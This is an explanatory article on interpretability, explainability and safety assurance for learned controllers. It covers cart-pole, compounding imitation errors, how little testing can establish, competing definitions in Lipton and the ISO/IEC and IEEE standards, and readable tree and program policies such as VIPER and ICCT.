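# Interpretability, Transparency and Assurance of Behaviour in Learned Controllers

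## Learned controllers and what it means to assure them

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical system. Engineers train it on data or experience instead of writing its rules by hand, which was the older practice. It is often a neural network, in effect a very long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. It may keep a car in its lane, land an aircraft or balance the load on a power grid. In each case, the controller takes in measurements, outputs an action, and repeats the cycle a moment later.

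An engineer who writes an autopilot by hand can explain the reason for each rule. Nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network, and they are hard to read. Partly for that reason, researchers, companies and regulators ask for controllers that people can understand, which they call interpretable, explainable or transparent. These words have several meanings, and many people take them to imply safety. Whether they do imply safety depends on what counts as evidence that a controller is safe, which in turn depends on how the controller works.

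### The controller and the plant

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment in enough detail to predict what it will do next under a given action. The controller's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing an action based on the state, so π(s) is the action it takes in state s.

The standard small example is cart-pole. A cart runs on a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the cart. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a widely used simulated version, in which the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The only two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right, both with a fixed force. The simulator starts each of the four state values at a random number between −0.05 and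 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole starts less than three degrees from upright. An attempt, or episode, fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps.

A controller and its plant form a closed loop, because each action changes the next measurement. The state evolves as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)), where π is the controller and f describes the physics of the plant. The next state depends on both functions, so a controller can only be judged safe or unsafe for a specified plant.

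Suppose the state is a single number x, the distance from some target. On its own, the plant would multiply x by a at every step. The controller subtracts half of the current x, so xₜ₊₁ = (a − 0.5)xₜ. If a is 1.2, the distance shrinks by 30 percent at each step and the system settles. If a is 1.6, the distance grows by 10 percent at each step, and after fifty steps it is 117 times what it was. The controller is identical and easy to read in both cases, but you can't tell from it whether the system will settle unless you also know a. On a real cart, a longer pole, a weaker motor or a slow sensor could make the same kind of difference.

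### Two ways of training

In reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trial and error. A training program runs it through many episodes, scores the outcomes using a number called the reward, and adjusts the controller so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In cart-pole, the reward is one point per step, so a perfect 500-step episode earns 500 points.

In imitation learning, engineers record which action an expert takes in which state, then fit the controller to predict that action from the state. The expert is either a person or a slower program that already does the task well.

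Both methods optimise an average, and a controller can have a high average and still fail on rare occasions. A cart-pole controller that lasts all 500 steps in 99 episodes and drops the pole at step 100 in the hundredth still scores 496. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) took cart-pole controllers with near-maximal average reward and tried to prove that each would stay within the limits for 200 steps from every permitted start. They could not prove this for any of them, and for one the proof reached only step 27. Their method is conservative, so a failed proof does not show that the pole would fall. It does show that a near-maximal average reward establishes very little about the worst case, even in cart-pole, where the reward tracks exactly what safety requires.

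### Why small errors compound

Imitation learning also shows most clearly how mistakes compound in the loop. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the examples a program meets in use resemble those it trained on, but a controller's own actions break this assumption. An expert keeps the pole close to vertical, so the recordings contain few states in which the pole leans by eight degrees. If the learner lets it drift that far, the learner has hardly any examples to go on, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

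*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, whereas independent errors would give only Tε. In one of its examples, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last answer, so one error makes every later answer wrong until a second error cancels it. With an error rate of 1 percent and a sequence of 100 items, the paper's formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes instead of one.

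Their remedy, called DAgger, runs the learner in the loop while the expert records the right action for each state the learner reaches. The training program adds these labelled states to the data and refits the controller. After enough rounds, the data cover the states the learner tends to reach. The learner then does worse than the expert by roughly uTε, where u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the harm grows only in proportion to time.

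Some plants do not allow recovery, so u can be as large as T and error can again grow quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains compounding as an inability to recover after a mistake, and proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids it, even one that can query the expert during training. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Replacing the expert with the learner creates a different loop, which is not guaranteed to be stable. The same paper finds ways to limit the error, such as using demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. Still, a low error rate on recorded data is weak evidence of how a controller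 will behave once it is controlling the plant.

### Specification, verification, validation, assurance

Checking a controller requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the controller must do. For cart-pole, the specification could be that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre at every step up to 500, from every start in the permitted range. This is stricter than requiring a high average score, which a controller can achieve even if it fails from some starts.

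Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Engineers can do this by running the system many times or by mathematical proof, which is called formal verification. Validation means checking that the specification and the system are what the users need. Suppose the real pole carries a glass of water that spills at five degrees. A controller can pass verification against the 12-degree limit but fail validation because the limit is wrong. It can also pass in simulation but fail in a workshop where the track has friction.

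Assurance is the wider aim, meaning confidence, justified by evidence, that a system behaves acceptably in its stated conditions. For a vehicle, those conditions are the operational design domain, for example dry city streets below a certain speed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared domain. AI assurance includes verification, validation, robustness testing, monitoring and controls on the training data, since a trained model's behaviour depends on that data. EASA lists transparency and explainability as a separate theme but advises authorities to consider the themes together.

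Developers often gather their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes its own as a formal account of how it decides that the system can go on public roads without a driver. A safety case can draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Tests, on the road or in simulation, which show what the system did in the situations somebody tried.
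- Proofs, which cover every situation within a mathematical model of the plant and are only as good as that model.
- Monitoring in service, which catches what the tests missed, though only after people have begun to depend on the system.
- Understanding of the design, meaning that somebody can say why the controller acts as it does and can check that the reasons hold.

### How much testing can show

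Testing is the most familiar of these, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate it can establish. If a controller has probability p of failing in any one trial, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest plausible p, which satisfies n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so after n trials without failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

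For cart-pole, 1,000 test episodes without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. That result is still compatible with nearly 3,000 dropped poles in a million episodes. Counting steps instead of episodes does not help. The test contains half a million steps, but they are not independent trials because each step depends on the one before.

Road traffic demands far lower rates. Kalra and Paddock's RAND study *Driving to Safety* starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

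Human drivers have become slightly safer since. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the American road safety regulator, puts the death rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the unit as deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that driverless cars match this rate would take about 294 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even with no deaths over that distance, the rule would only put their death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. The comparison is rough, because Waymo drives in a handful of cities and advises against using a national average, but the company also reports that it has too few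 miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Driving can measure how often less rare events happen. Kalra and Paddock expected a few million miles to be enough for injuries and crashes, provided the cars performed perfectly. Waymo now reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. This is strong evidence, but gathering it took hundreds of millions of miles of driving that exposed passengers and other road users to a risk not yet known.

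In aviation, the required testing can become impractical. Under the rule of three, an authority that wanted confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours would need three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

The rule also assumes that every trial tests the same controller under the conditions of later use. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for learned controllers, because developers often retrain them and move them to new places. Strictly, the count of trials should restart with each new version. Waymo instead pools its miles across software releases, because splitting them would weaken the statistics. It uses its safety framework and safety case to judge whether a new release is ready, and the road record later provides a check on that judgement.

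So anyone who wants to know in advance that failures will be very rare needs evidence besides tests. That evidence could be a proof, or it could come from understanding the controller, since a person who can follow its rule might find a fault that no test triggered. But the controller that pushes back by half was easy to follow, and it was safe with one plant and disastrous with another. What does understanding a controller add to the other evidence?

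## What interpretable, explainable and transparent mean

Researchers have used "interpretable" for different kinds of understanding. They have called a controller interpretable when an engineer can work out its next action by hand, and also when the engineer has only read a convincing account of one past decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers often declared a model interpretable without defining the word, and warned that such claims can have a "quasi-scientific character". *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) still found no definition that applies everywhere.

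Lipton distinguished transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is about what else one can learn from the model, with or without seeing how it works. Lipton wrote mainly about programs that predict an output from an input, and left reinforcement learning aside. The distinction still applies to a single decision by a controller, since π(s) also turns an input into an output, but it does not cover the closed loop.

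### Three kinds of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. For example, a simple cart-pole rule adds the pole's angle to half its angular velocity, then pushes the cart right if the sum is positive and left otherwise. Given an angle of 0.02 and an angular velocity of −0.10, a person can work out on paper that the sum is −0.03 and the rule pushes the cart left.

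A reasonable time varies between readers, but human patience and memory limit it. Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Decomposability means that every input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the cart-pole rule, the one-half is the weight given to the pole's motion relative to its lean. A decomposable model can still be slow to work through. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the example of a generalised additive model, which computes one curve for each input and adds up the results. A person can look at each curve separately, even if adding up fifty of them by hand would take hours.

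However, the meaning of a part can depend on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Old and ill people get vaccinated more often, so without those inputs the vaccine can appear to raise the risk.

Lipton's third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep learning has no such guarantee. Algorithmic transparency matters for controllers that developers keep retraining, but it does not make the trained model readable, since even a linear model with ten thousand inputs has it and is still hard to read.

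Later authors changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), it refers to the procedure that leads from input to output, not to training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also arranges the three kinds of transparency as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, a simulatable model need not be either. For example, a decision tree with three tests on an input labelled x17 is easy to simulate even if nobody knows what x17 measures and the tree's training method is poorly understood.

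### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training. It may be a sentence, an image with part of it highlighted, or a set of similar past cases. Lipton pointed out that people explain themselves in this way, since nobody can inspect the workings of their own brain. The approach appeals to engineers because they can keep an opaque model that performs well and still explain it.

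Such an explanation is global if it describes how the model decides in general, and local if it describes one decision. The difference matters in control because a local explanation can be exactly right and still mislead about how the controller behaves elsewhere. Suppose x is again the distance from a target, and the controller outputs x³ − x, where an output of opposite sign to x pushes the system back towards the target. At x = 0.1 the output is −0.099, so "it pushes back in proportion to the distance" is a very good local explanation. At x = 2 the output is +6, which pushes the system further from the target.

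*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most available methods have this weakness, and are at best reliable locally but misleading globally. The longer 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes the same point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

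An explanation can also be wrong about the decision it describes. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the output, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. Lipton's 2018 version describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned by reinforcement to choose actions and another learned to put the first model's strategy into words. The second model was trained on human players' explanations, so its training rewarded it for sounding like them but didn't ensure that its explanations matched what caused the first model's actions.

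ISO/IEC technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), makes a similar distinction between a rationale and a justification. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information that would be enough to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used it. The specification accepts either as an explanation, and notes that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension over faithfulness. It uses a separate term, behavioural accuracy, for how closely decisions reached from an explanation match the system's decisions.

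Accuracy of this kind does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose a cart-pole network always pushes the cart in the direction the pole is swinging, and in every recorded case the pole was also leaning in that direction. The explanation "it pushes towards the side the pole leans to" then predicts every recorded action, but it fails the first time the pole leans right while swinging back to the left. This failure matters for safety because it occurs in a situation the recordings did not contain. Leue and colleagues propose making the correctness of explanations part of the definition of explainability.

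### What is different about controllers

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026; first appeared July 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on controllers that learn by trial and error. It finds no agreement on how to classify the work. Earlier surveys sorted methods by their scope and timing, by the part of reinforcement learning they drew on, or by a theory of causes. Saulières sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or one action in one situation.

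Understanding a single action is much easier than understanding a sequence of them. Applying the cart-pole rule by hand takes perhaps ten seconds, but an episode has up to 500 steps, so applying it at every step could take about 83 minutes. Calculating how the cart and pole move after each push takes longer still and requires their equations of motion. Someone who can explain every action may therefore be unable to predict where the cart will be in five seconds.

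The survey also treats explaining a controller's inputs as separate from explaining its rule. Some methods leave the policy as it is and make the states, actions and dynamics readable. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows why readable inputs matter with two decision trees for recognising handwritten digits. Both trees are three questions deep and have readable rules. One uses inputs that a person can name, such as the number of corners. The other uses the brightness of individual pixels and is more accurate, getting half the digits right, but a reader cannot tell why it tests those pixels.

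A readable model can also serve as either an explanation of a controller or the controller itself. Researchers often train a small tree to copy a neural network, a process called distillation. If the network still controls the plant, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong wherever the two disagree. If the tree replaces the network, reading it shows the actual control rule. Saulières uses "explanation" for both readable policies and accounts of opaque ones, which is convenient for a survey but hides this difference.

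In system identification, which means building a model of the plant from measurements, control engineers call a model white-box if it comes entirely from known physics. For cart-pole, that would be Newton's laws with the measured masses and pole length. A grey-box model takes its equations from physics but estimates some constants, such as friction, from data. A black-box model is any formula that fits the data, and its parameters need not represent anything physical.

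These labels don't depend on how easy a model is to read. The equation xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − u is easy to calculate by hand, but it is a black-box model if someone merely fitted the 1.2 to data. A white-box model of a power station may contain thousands of equations. In machine learning, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. ISO/IEC use "opaque box" for a system that people cannot understand from its structure and "closed box" for one that gives programs access only to its outputs. An engineer who calls a controller white-box could therefore mean that its code is open, that its rule is simple, or that its designers started from physics.

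### Definitions in standards

The engineering association IEEE published standard 7001-2021 to set measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. The standard's guiding principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did (IEEE, 2022). This principle concerns past behaviour, so it is more useful for investigating accidents than for predicting them.

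*IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by the standard's drafters, explains how the levels work in the draft. There is a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. For a robot's users, a manual meets level 1 and an interactive simulation meets level 2. Level 3 requires the robot to answer "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires it to answer "what would you do if…?" For accident investigators, level 1 is a recording device, and level 4 is a log that includes the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions.

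An assessor checks only whether each feature is present. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot with an adequate manual would pass. The drafters warn that calling such a system "compliant" without further detail would be misleading. They also left open the hard question of whether a system, such as a neural network, is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand the resulting behaviour.

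The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest, relevant information from the system or its designers, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the draft as covering transparency broadly but explainability in a fairly limited way, and adds items such as the system's confidence in its answers.

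The 2022 standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, lists explainability and transparency as separate properties. The trade body ITI (2022) reproduces its definition of explainability as the ability of a system to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. The explanation should show why the system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. Read literally, this definition excludes a small decision tree that only outputs actions, because the tree doesn't express the factors behind them. ISO/IEC TS 6254 would include the tree, because it defines explainability as whatever enables a given audience to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour, including by direct inspection.

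The two documents also define transparency differently. Under 22989, developers make appropriate information available to the people concerned. TS 6254 changed "made available" to "communicated", so a file that nobody knows about would arguably satisfy only the older wording.

These definitions conflict in ways that matter to anyone reading a claim about a controller:

- In the IEEE draft, explainability is a part of transparency. TS 6254 states that its concept of explainability does not include transparency.
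- The IEEE draft reserves explainability for non-experts. TS 6254 allows any audience, so a controller that only its engineers can follow could still qualify. EASA, similarly, separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that crews need in operation.
- For Lipton, transparency means that people can understand the mechanism. For ISO and IEC, it means that they receive information about the system. In ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), access to internal elements is one entry in a long list that also covers governance, intended purposes and precluded uses.
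- Lipton's simulatability belongs to the model. In TS 6254 it is the ability to work out the output from whatever information somebody has provided, which could be a post-hoc explanation.

Suppose one supplier seals a ten-leaf decision tree inside a braking unit and publishes nothing, while a competitor uses a large neural network and publishes its test results, limitations and training data. The decision tree is the more transparent mechanism in Lipton's sense, but the competitor's product is far more transparent by the ISO and IEC definition.

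### Measuring interpretability

Human trials are slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a count as a proxy for interpretability. For decision trees, they count the nodes or the leaves (the end points, which each specify an action). In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and cut branches while checking the reward. Cutting their cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six did not reduce its performance.

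Leaf counts can be used to compare two trees, but not to compare a tree with a network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object that leaf counts also don't reflect how people use a tree, since one decision follows a single path and skips the rest. They therefore measured the time a computer takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes, a simple form of description length, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. These measures follow Lipton's remark that simulatability could depend either on the work needed for one output or on the size of the whole model.

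To make the comparison fair, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as plain Python that does one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type but very different sizes received nearly the same scores, because efficient software hid the extra work. After the rewrite, trees scored as more interpretable than networks when measured by time, but networks could beat trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

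The two measures can rank the same models differently. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses ten of them. A cart-pole network with two hidden layers of four neurons each contains 50 numbers, but each decision takes 40 multiplications. The network counts as more interpretable if the measure is the length of the full description, and the tree does if the measure is the work needed to follow one decision.

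Neither measure covers decomposability. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022), Wang, Xiao and colleagues tried to measure it for small networks. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its output from the robot's state, and treated each path through the tree as a kind of behaviour, such as walking. They then scored whether the neuron responded consistently during one behaviour, and whether it was tied to that behaviour more than to others. A high score suggests that a neuron serves a single function but doesn't prove it, because the behaviours themselves come from a fitted tree.

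None of these measures accounts for whether a reader can understand the inputs. If an engineer replaced "pole angle" with an unlabelled output from another network, the rule would become meaningless to a reader, but its leaf count and running time would stay the same. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one. The measures also leave out the plant. Kohler and colleagues added up the controller's computing time over whole episodes, since an operator may have to apply a rule many times, but the total excludes the work of predicting how the plant responds.

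The direct test of interpretability is whether people can predict what a model will do. The results can contradict people's impressions. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

### Comparing the senses

The senses differ most in how much they reveal about what a controller will do next.

| Sense | What a person can do with it | What it reveals about future behaviour |
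|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Work out the action for a given input by hand | The exact action for that input, but not which inputs will arrive |
| Decomposability | Name what each part stands for and notice one that looks wrong | How a change in one input would affect the action, if the inputs mean what their labels say |
| Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense | Predict whether training will reach a solution | Whether retraining will work, but not how the new controller will act |
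| Local post-hoc explanation | See what appears to have mattered in one decision | Something about very similar inputs, if the explanation is faithful |
| Global post-hoc explanation | Learn the controller's usual habits | Typical actions, but perhaps not rare ones |
| White-box plant model | Calculate the next state from the present state and action | The trajectory, if the controller is also known and the physics is right |
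| Transparency in the IEEE and ISO/IEC sense | Obtain a manual, a log or test results | Whatever those documents happen to establish |

A car might brake and steer using a decision tree with 100 leaves. A neural network computes the tree's inputs from the camera image: the gap to the vehicle ahead, the speed at which the gap is closing, and the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

The tree contains 99 tests. If it is well balanced, no decision needs more than seven of them, so a person who knows the three numbers can easily simulate it. Nobody can simulate the whole controller, because the step from image to numbers may involve millions of weights. The numbers may also not match their labels, even though the familiar quantities in every test make the tree look decomposable. The engineers trained the network to estimate the "gap to the vehicle ahead", but in heavy rain it may instead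 estimate the distance to a reflection.

Suppose the true gap is 9 metres but the network outputs 30. The tree's rules treat 30 metres as enough, so it does not brake. Its path from question to answer is a completely faithful explanation of what the tree did. A log of that path would help an accident investigator, but it would not have revealed before the crash that the distance was wrong.

The readable part is still useful. An engineer can go through all 100 leaves and check that the car brakes whenever the reported gap is short and closing fast. With a model of the car's brakes and tyres, the engineer can then calculate whether the car would stop in time. Both checks assume that the reported gap is close to the true one, and the engineer has to test the vision network to find out how often that is the case.

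## Controllers built to be read

The braking tree in the last example had 100 leaves and three named inputs. Engineers seldom write such a tree by hand. Researchers usually either train a neural network and then copy it into a tree or short program, or train the tree or program directly. Others keep a neural network but make it small enough, they hope, for people to follow each neuron.

### Copying a network into a tree

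The best-known copying method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed because trees are easier to prove things about than networks. Trees are hard to train by trial and error. An older method that tried this on cart-pole scored only 104 points out of 200 after 200,000 practice episodes. VIPER therefore starts from a trained network and uses DAgger, with the network as the expert:

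1. In the first round, the network controls the plant. The training program records each state and the network's action in it.
2. In later rounds, the latest tree controls the plant. The program records the states the tree reaches and the action the network would have taken in each.
3. The program adds these states to all the earlier ones.
4. It draws a new training set from the collection, picking states more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
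5. A standard algorithm fits a new tree to this set, and the loop returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that performed best. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds and recorded ten runs of play in each.

The weighting in step 4 needs an estimate of how much each action is worth. Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the controller takes action a in state s and the network takes over afterwards. V(s) is the total if the network also chooses the first action. The weight of a state is

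w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the reward that the worst possible action would lose. Some training methods do not produce Q. In that case VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action, so a state gets a high weight if the network almost rules out one of the actions.

Suppose a cart-pole network predicts 480 more points when the pole is nearly upright, or 479 if the first push goes the wrong way. The state's weight is the difference, 1. When the pole is leaning and falling fast, the network predicts 400 more points, but only 10 after a wrong push, so the weight is 390. If 20 of 10,000 recorded states are of the second kind and the rest are of the first, those 20 make up 0.2 percent of the recordings but about 44 percent of a training set sampled in proportion to weight.

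Plain imitation counts every disagreement with the network equally, so the tree-fitting algorithm uses most of its splits on common states, where either action would do, and reaches the few critical states only after the tree has grown large. Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a row of positions has a prize of T points near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. Plain imitation would select a controller that always goes left over one that always goes right. The first agrees with the expert everywhere except at the one position where it should turn off to collect the prize, and it scores nothing. The second disagrees almost everywhere but scores within one point of the maximum.

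In Pong, the weighting made the trees about ten times smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On a version of cart-pole in which the cart also had to move right, a tree with one test and two leaves achieved a perfect score.

The weighting also improves the theoretical guarantee. Plain DAgger's bound of about uTε grows with u, the harm one wrong action can do. In cart-pole, u can be as large as T because dropping the pole loses all later reward. Weighting the errors removes the factor u, and the loss stays proportional to T as long as the tree is accurate in the critical states. However, the proof assumes a property that tree-fitting algorithms lack, so it motivates VIPER but the guarantee does not cover it.

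### Programs instead of trees

A decision tree that tests one input at a time is a very restricted program. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which Verma and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a trained network to guide the search for a policy written in a small programming language. Bastani and colleagues noted that neural networks outperformed the resulting programs even on cart-pole.

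Later methods dropped the guiding network. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for programs that assign jobs to machines in a factory. Each program is either one of five standard scheduling rules, such as "shortest job first", or a conditional of the form "if B then one program, else another". The condition B is true when a weighted sum of five named measurements, such as the share of machines that are free, is above zero.

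The search has two levels. The outer level changes the program's structure at random, for instance by replacing a branch or swapping one rule for another. For each new structure, the inner level adjusts the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. The best program becomes the starting point for the next round. Hu and colleagues report that 100 training episodes were enough to beat both the standard rules and neural networks.

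One of the programs they found begins with this condition, where the letters stand for the five measurements:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

If the condition holds, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If all five measurements were 0.5, the total would be 0.235, so the condition would hold. In Lipton's terms, the program is easy to simulate, because the calculation takes a minute by hand and a factory manager would recognise the rule it selects. It is harder to decompose, because the manager might struggle to explain why the last measurement, which describes how evenly the shortest remaining operations are spread, should count more than twice as much as the share of free machines.

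### Training a tree directly

A tree copied from a network can differ from it. Training a tree directly avoids this, but gradient descent, the method used to train networks, is hard to apply to trees. It makes many small changes to the numbers, each in the direction that improves the result. A tree's tests have yes-or-no answers, and a small change in a threshold usually changes none of them, so the gradient is zero.

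Earlier researchers softened the tests. A soft test outputs

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))),

a number between 0 and 1, where x is the list of inputs, w their weights, b the threshold and α the steepness. Every input then goes partly down both branches, so the tree can learn by gradient descent but nobody can read it. After training, the researchers kept only the largest weight in each test and made every answer a firm yes or no.

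This conversion can ruin the controller. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), converting a soft tree cut its score on a pole-balancing task from the maximum of 1,000 to 5. On a lane-keeping task, the score fell from 465 to about −43,500.

The interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT) uses firm yes-or-no answers throughout training, so engineers later read the same tree that was trained. Suppose a test has inputs 2 and 3, weights 2 and 1, and threshold 1. The ICCT keeps only the larger weight, calculates 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and takes the "yes" branch because 3 is positive. The training program treats the answer as the soft value, 0.95, only when calculating how to adjust the weights.

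Each leaf of an ICCT contains a short formula instead of a fixed action, so the tree can steer smoothly. For example, one tree lands a simulated spacecraft. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero, the tree sets the main engine to 2.1 times the tilt plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the tilt minus 0.5. At a tilt of 0.1, it sets the main engine to 0.41 and the side engines to 0.48.

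On this task, the trees that were easier to read scored lower. With eight leaves and one input per formula, the tree scored 190, just below the 200 that counts as a successful landing. With two inputs per formula it scored 258, and with all eight it scored 300, about the same as a network with 68,610 parameters. The last tree has only 165 parameters, but each leaf adds up eight terms for each engine.

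The study's headline gain of 33 percent over neural networks comes from a multi-lane traffic task and is measured against the average of three networks. The gain over the best of the three was about 3 percent. Direct training also didn't always beat copying. When Paleja and colleagues restricted both kinds of tree to fixed actions at the leaves, trees copied with DAgger scored higher on three of the six tasks. But the copying has to include situations the tree reaches while it is in control, as it does with DAgger. On lane keeping, a tree fitted only to recordings of the network scored −359 with 256 leaves, while a DAgger tree scored 395 with 16.

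Paleja and colleagues also tested small trees on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, over ten episodes each. A four-leaf tree with two inputs per formula caused no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. One with a single input per formula, which is easier to read, attempted 30 unsafe lane changes. The largest network had one collision and three unsafe lane changes, but a medium-sized network had no such incidents. Ten episodes without an incident are still consistent with incidents in up to about 26 percent of episodes, so the ranking is uncertain. In these tests, though, neither size nor readability predicted which controllers changed lanes safely.

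SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, likewise trains trees with firm tests by gradient descent, so they need no conversion afterwards. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, October 2026), a follow-on to ICCT, trains trees to output several future actions at once, so that users can understand a sequence of actions as well as a single one. In one version, the plant carries out only the first action, and a screen shows the user the rest. The displayed plan is a forecast, because the tree may choose differently a moment later. The trees that worked best began as copies of an already trained policy. They matched networks on three of four tasks with up to 80 percent fewer parameters.

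### Cutting a tree down

Pruning can shrink a trained tree that is too large to read. Ringer and Tokic compared three pruning methods. One limits the tree's depth, and another turns a branch into a leaf once nearly all the examples in it call for the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and removes the least-used nodes in batches. After each batch, it measures the average reward again. If the reward has dropped too far, it halves the batch and tries each half separately, until it has found the nodes that matter.

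Reducing the number of leaves did not always lower the score. On a spacecraft-landing task, the average score fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, but rose to 206 with 32. Scores also varied greatly between episodes, with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 160, so these averages poorly predict the score for any single landing.

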